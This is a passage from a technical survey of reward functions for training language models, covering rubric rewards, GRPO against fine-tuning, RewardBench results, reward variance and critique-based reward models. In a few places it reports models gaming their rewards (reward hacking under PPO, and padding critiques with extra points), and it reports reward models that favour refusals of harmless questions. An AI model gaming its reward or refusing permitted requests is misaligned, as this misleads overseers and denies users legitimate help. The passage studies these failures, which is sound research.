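Grouping makes the easy items worth less. If the other two items in a group of three each hold half the time, independently, satisfying the third earns the group's points only a quarter of the time. In the bicarbonate example, suppose the dose and the warning form one group and the other two items form another. The dangerous answer drops from 0.66 to 0.34, while the correct dose with a warning scores 0.66. But the correct dose without a warning scores 0, so grouping can penalize a short, correct answer. The researchers' full method also rewrites each group and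 adds conditions that void it, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on appropriateness, still well below the untrained model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the sample answers that came with the rubric dataset did much better on appropriateness, scoring 66.3. On HealthBench, SFT also beat reinforcement learning on the summed rubric, by 35.1 to 31.9 at four billion parameters and 40.4 to 36.4 at eight billion. But on GPQA-Diamond, SFT lowered the larger model's score by 12 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 7. Across seven benchmarks, the two methods were within a point of each other at both sizes. These results give little reason to prefer reinforcement learning on a summed rubric when good sample answers are available.

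Medicine was also the worst case. In blind comparisons without a rubric, two judge models chose the untrained model's medical answers more often, one in 66% of cases and the other in 94%. For writing, both almost always chose the model trained on rubrics. For science, one judge chose the untrained model 1% of the time and the other 90%, which shows how much a result can depend on the choice of judge.

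Other remedies are meant to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes items at each training step, so the policy never trains on the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training.

### GRPO and filtered fine-tuning with the same checker

GRUE never gave its supervised baseline the reward. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) did, in a small experiment where GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning used the same prompts and checker. Each problem applies a series of steps to a range of integers. An example is to take the numbers from 10 to 30, keep the multiples of 3, keep the odd ones and add them up. A program can check the answer, 63, exactly.

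Both methods trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on at most 100 problems. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the original model answered each problem 192 times, and SFT ran on the correct answers. GRPO generated new answers at each of its 300 steps and learned from the wrong ones too. For each of three sets of training problems, Chaudhry tried nine configurations of the supervised method and only one of GRPO, so poor tuning of the baseline is an unlikely explanation for the results. The untrained model solved 67.3% of the test problems, and the trained models solved:

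| Training problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy ones | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 73 that the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

GRPO led by 8.4, 9.2 and 10.9 points. Most of its improvement came on hard problems, which were rare in the supervised method's training data. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers were to hard problems, because the original model seldom solved them. A limit on the number of answers per problem might have narrowed the gap.

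Chaudhry then repeated the supervised method in three rounds, sampling from the latest model each time. This raised its score on the 73 problems to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO learning from wrong answers, refreshing its samples 300 times instead of three, or using a higher learning rate. The 3.2-point gain is uncertain, since running the same test on another machine could change a score by 2.3 points.

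The reward mattered here, unlike in the translation experiment, where a constant reward had worked as well as BLEU. With random rewards, GRPO lowered the score to 47.7%. GRPO made the model more likely to succeed on the first attempt but did not extend what it could do. Given 64 attempts, the original model solved 98% of a set of 100 problems, slightly more than the GRPO models did.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of learning from wrong answers. It trained models to read two to five programs and pick the one that works without running any. Both GRPO and the supervised method, RAFT, generated new answers throughout training, but RAFT learned only from the correct ones.

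GRPO picked the right program more often than RAFT at every size, by about 12.6 percentage points. When the models had to rank all the programs, GRPO's lead in Kendall's tau (multiplied by 100) grew from 7.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 10.8 at 14 billion. The larger RAFT models were also unstable, and their rewards stopped rising or fell during training. For the largest model, learning from wrong answers made little difference when the faulty programs were nearly correct. GRPO picked the right one 66.8% of the time and RAFT 65.2%.

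Training on fresh samples mattered less for larger models. At 1.5 billion parameters, offline DPO trailed GRPO by 23.3 points, partly because the small DPO model gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time. At 14 billion, the gap was 6.7 points, and DPO cost about a fifth as much. A developer with a large model and a limited budget might reasonably choose DPO.

Programs and counting problems have correct answers, so these two studies provide only indirect evidence about human preferences. Their checkers reliably identified bad answers, so it was safe to make those answers less likely. But a judge of medical advice may reject a short, correct reply because it omits a rubric item, and a method that learns from rejected answers would then make that reply less likely.

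## Tests of the reward functions themselves

Researchers can look for this kind of mistake before training by scoring answers whose relative quality they already know. A reward function that often prefers the worse answer is a poor substitute for human judgment. One that passes may still fail later, because training produces answers unlike those in the test. Training a model on the reward and asking people whether the model improved is more convincing, but it is slow and expensive. Most researchers run the first test and hope it predicts whether people would see an improvement.

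### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used test of reward models. Each item contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The chosen answer is better for a reason that a person can verify, such as a bug in the rejected answer's code. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen answer scores higher, so random scores would give about 50% accuracy.

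The 2,985 main items cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The final score also includes test sets from older collections of human preferences, which count half as much as the other sections. In the 2024 paper, the best open model, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall, with 97.3 on reasoning but only 76.8 on difficult chat.

An average score can hide serious faults. In some of the difficult pairs, the rejected answer is well written but responds to a slightly different prompt. Starling, a 34-billion-parameter model, chose correctly in only 31% of these pairs, which is worse than guessing. On safety, UltraRM-13b preferred a refusal to a dangerous answer 18% of the time. A Qwen chat model did so 93% of the time, but it also tended to prefer refusals when a harmless question contained an alarming word.

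Lambert and colleagues also tested the implicit rewards of DPO models. The 70-billion-parameter DPO version of Tülu 2 scored 76.1 overall but only 52.8 on the older human preferences, where ArmoRM scored 74.3. The two models had different training data, so the comparison only loosely supports the finding that a separate reward model predicts preferences better than a DPO policy.

Scores on RewardBench soon approached the maximum. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, had a reported score of 95.0. The paper also describes a reward model whose developers removed 4,957 training pairs because they overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. Some high scores may therefore have come partly from training on data that overlapped with the test.

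*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real users. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

The sixth domain, Ties, has prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.0 for brown would pass. Scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.5 would fail even though they rank the answers in the same order, because a policy trained on them would learn to say "red" far more strongly than it learned to avoid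 "brown".

The best model in the paper, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 84.1. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) lists it at the same score, ahead of a 32-billion-parameter judge that uses rubrics, which scored 82.3.

INF-ORM dropped from 95.0 on the first benchmark to 76.5 on the second. Part of the drop comes from the format, because the second benchmark requires a model to rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that wins 95% of its pairs would do this about 86% of the time if the comparisons were independent. That accounts for roughly half the drop, and the rest suggests that the new questions are harder.

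Scores were lowest for following precise instructions, where the wrong answers break a constraint from IFBench. The Skywork model scored 66.3% and INF-ORM 41.9%, which is a good reason to check such constraints with a program rather than a reward model.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

High accuracy in a reward function is useful for training only if it predicts how good the trained model will be. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes this relationship as an open question. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it with human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

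The researchers chose nine reward models that did well on RewardBench. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then used each reward model's scores to build a separate preference dataset. For each prompt, the top-scoring answer was the preferred one, and an answer from a randomly chosen rank was the rejected one. They trained a copy of Llama on each dataset with DPO and put all nine on Chatbot Arena for a blind vote.

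The table also gives each reward model's accuracy at choosing a correct answer over an incorrect one, on questions with checkable answers:

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *Llama without this training* | – | 1178 |
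| Skywork 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Only the first four trained models were clearly better than the original Llama, and the largest reward model produced the lowest score. Even the best gain was modest, since a 38-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of comparisons.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. All nine models had done well on RewardBench, so the correlation doesn't mean a low score is desirable. A test that separates good reward models from bad ones may still fail to rank the good ones.

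Frick and colleagues then looked for a better predictor among 12 metrics in 12 domains. The best was accuracy at predicting individual human votes in 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons, which they report had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores. How well a reward model ranked whole language models had almost no relation to the outcome. This makes sense for DPO, which learns from individual pairs rather than averages.

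The correlation of 0.77 is very uncertain, though, because it comes from only nine cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it was the best result among many metrics. The test pairs also came from the same website as the final votes. Four of the researchers had helped develop Athene, which supplied the top two reward models, but the voting was blind, so favoritism is unlikely to explain those models' ranking.

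### Best-of-n and PPO need different things

Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models, using automatic benchmarks instead of votes. For best-of-n sampling, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from the same supervised model. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose. This is good evidence that the benchmark can help in picking a reward model for best-of-n.

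The results differed when the researchers used PPO with 17 reward models to train the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but among reward models that suited the policy being trained, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of similar quality. These policies roughly matched a DPO model trained on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3. The best PPO policy beat the DPO model, but the researchers reported the best checkpoint of each PPO run, which favors PPO.

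Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. They had started from Llama's Instruct model, while the policy came from the Tülu line. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts than PPO used. Weakening the KL penalty did not remove the gap between reward models that shared the policy's origin and those that did not. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than just download the reward model.

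### Why an accurate reward can train a policy slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy gradient also depends on their spacing. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spacing by the reward variance:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Reward variance is the variance of the scores over answers that the current policy would write. If the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, the variance is low and the gradient is close to zero. The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold.

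Suppose a policy has three possible answers, and C really is better than B, which is better than A. Reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ both rank them correctly:

| Answer | Starting probability | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Probability after one step on $r_1$ | Probability after one step on $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.588 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.494 | 0.402 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

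The average reward is 0.361 under $r_1$, with a variance of 0.196, compared with 0.049 and 0.012 under $r_2$. The last two columns assume that the policy stores an adjustable number for each answer and converts these numbers into probabilities. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes each number by the answer's probability times its advantage. For B, the change is 0.39 × (0.9 − 0.361) ≈ 0.21 under $r_1$ but only 0.02 under $r_2$.

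One step on $r_1$ moves about a tenth of the total probability from A to B. Training on $r_2$ would take about nine steps to do the same, because its large gap in scores is between B and C, and the policy almost never generates C. Rescaling the scores would not fix this, since both functions already range from 0 to 1 and have the same standard deviation when the three answers are weighted equally. Best-of-n would choose the same answers under either function, because it uses only the order of the scores.

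Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a gold reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate but nearly flat reward by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order. These are four of the seven rewards they compared:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
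|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, partly because the comparison included the artificially flattened reward. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. For the first two passes, at least one imperfect reward model improved the policy faster than the gold model did.

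That advantage was temporary. With longer training, the gains from imperfect rewards leveled off sooner, and over-optimization could lower the true reward. Low enough accuracy also hurts from the start. In a second experiment, the reward model with the worst RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but not the largest rise in the true reward.

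The second experiment also showed that the best reward model depended on the policy. This could help explain why PPO did badly with reward models from another line, although Malik and colleagues did not report the variance needed to check. A benchmark of fixed answers cannot measure that variance, because it depends on the answers a particular policy generates.

The theory covers plain policy gradients, and Razin and colleagues say its implications extend to GRPO. But GRPO should reduce the problem in the example. If a group contains two copies of A and two of B, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and 1 under both reward functions. The drawback is that GRPO would do the same if the small gap between A and B were an error in the reward model.

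*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) extends the argument to individual errors. It argues that different errors affect a policy gradient in different ways, and criticizes accuracy tests for relying on the assumption that every departure from the true reward does harm.

### When people disagree

All these tests assume that one answer is better, but people often disagree about which one. According to Lambert and colleagues, labelers disagreed so often on older preference test sets that accuracy on those sets has a ceiling of 60% to 70%. In AlpacaFarm, people agreed with one another about 66% of the time, and GRUE's raters also agreed only weakly.

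Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B for every prompt. Two randomly chosen people will agree 58% of the time, since 0.7² + 0.3² is 0.58. A reward model that always predicts the majority will match 70% of individual votes, and no reward model can do better without knowing who is voting. In the Chatbot Arena data from Frick and colleagues, the best system, a panel of LLM judges, matched 68.6% of votes. The panel may have been close to the limit for this data, or it may have missed real patterns, and accuracy alone can't show which.

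AlpacaFarm imitated disagreement by flipping labels at random, as if people disagreed only by mistake. But *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as vague requests or differences over style. For example, two people may both judge carefully and still disagree because one wants a short answer and the other wants a detailed one. The researchers found that neither standard reward models nor LLM judges account for such disagreements.

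A single reward function cannot represent disagreement among users. If 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones, the usual formula fits their votes with a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. It gives the same gap if every user is nearly indifferent and picks the short answer 60% of the time. Adapting the model to each user would help the first group but make little difference to the second.

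Training then makes the majority's small lead much larger. If the reference model writes short and long answers equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of a short answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. It therefore writes short answers 98% of the time, and the 40% who want long ones almost never get them. Recording only the majority's choice for each pair would make this worse, because the dataset would contain no record of the minority's preference.

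Reward models could instead predict a range of scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests a Gaussian reward model, which represents a reward as a bell curve. The Gaussian model did about as well as a standard reward model in best-of-n sampling, but under PPO it quickly deteriorated through reward hacking, while the paper's own method remained stable. But another reward model graded the results, so they don't show whether people with minority preferences would get better answers.

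Another kind of test measures how well a reward model predicts what a particular person wants. Models that do well on general tests aren't necessarily good at this. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any domain. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 scored between 67% and 72%, and its 1-billion-parameter version beat it on questions about lifestyle and personal development. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model beat its 20-billion-parameter one in all three domains, so larger models don't seem to solve the problem.

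### Rewards learned from written critiques

Generative reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. Developers usually reward such a model whenever its choice matches the human label, but with only two options, it can be right by luck. The label also doesn't include the person's reason for choosing that answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, train these models using written critiques that supply the reason.

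The paper's comparison of the models' critiques with human ones suggested that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but above that range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34%) and a small open model (44%). Mathematics had far fewer such cases, because it is hard to reach the right number through bad reasoning.

Their training method adds a bonus for a good critique. Another language model extracts the main points from the human's critique and the reward model's, then calculates an F1 score, which balances the share of the model's points that match against the share of the human's points it covers. The reward is

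$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if only the verdict is right} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is at most 1. Suppose the human makes two main points and the model makes three. If one point matches, F1 is 0.4 and the model gets no bonus. If two match, F1 is 0.8 and it does. Counting only how many of the human's points the model covers led to reward hacking, since a model can cover more points simply by listing more.

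With this bonus, two reward models of 7 and 8 billion parameters predicted held-out preferences more accurately than when rewarded for verdicts alone. The improvement became steady after about 70 training steps. Because human critiques are expensive, Wang and colleagues also trained a separate model, MetaRM, to predict the reward where no human critique exists, and kept updating it as the reward model changed. Training with MetaRM worked about as well as using human critiques throughout.

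Comparison with human critiques can unfairly penalize a model's critique for making a valid point that the human missed. Wang and colleagues checked the method on only 49 examples. The inexpensive judge they used for training assessed 42 critiques correctly when it had a human critique for comparison, and 24 when it did not.

Critiques could also help separate disagreement from error. If one person chooses an answer because it is accurate and another rejects it as too long, their critiques show that they are applying different standards. The training method does not use this information, because it gives no reward for a well-argued critique that reaches the other verdict.
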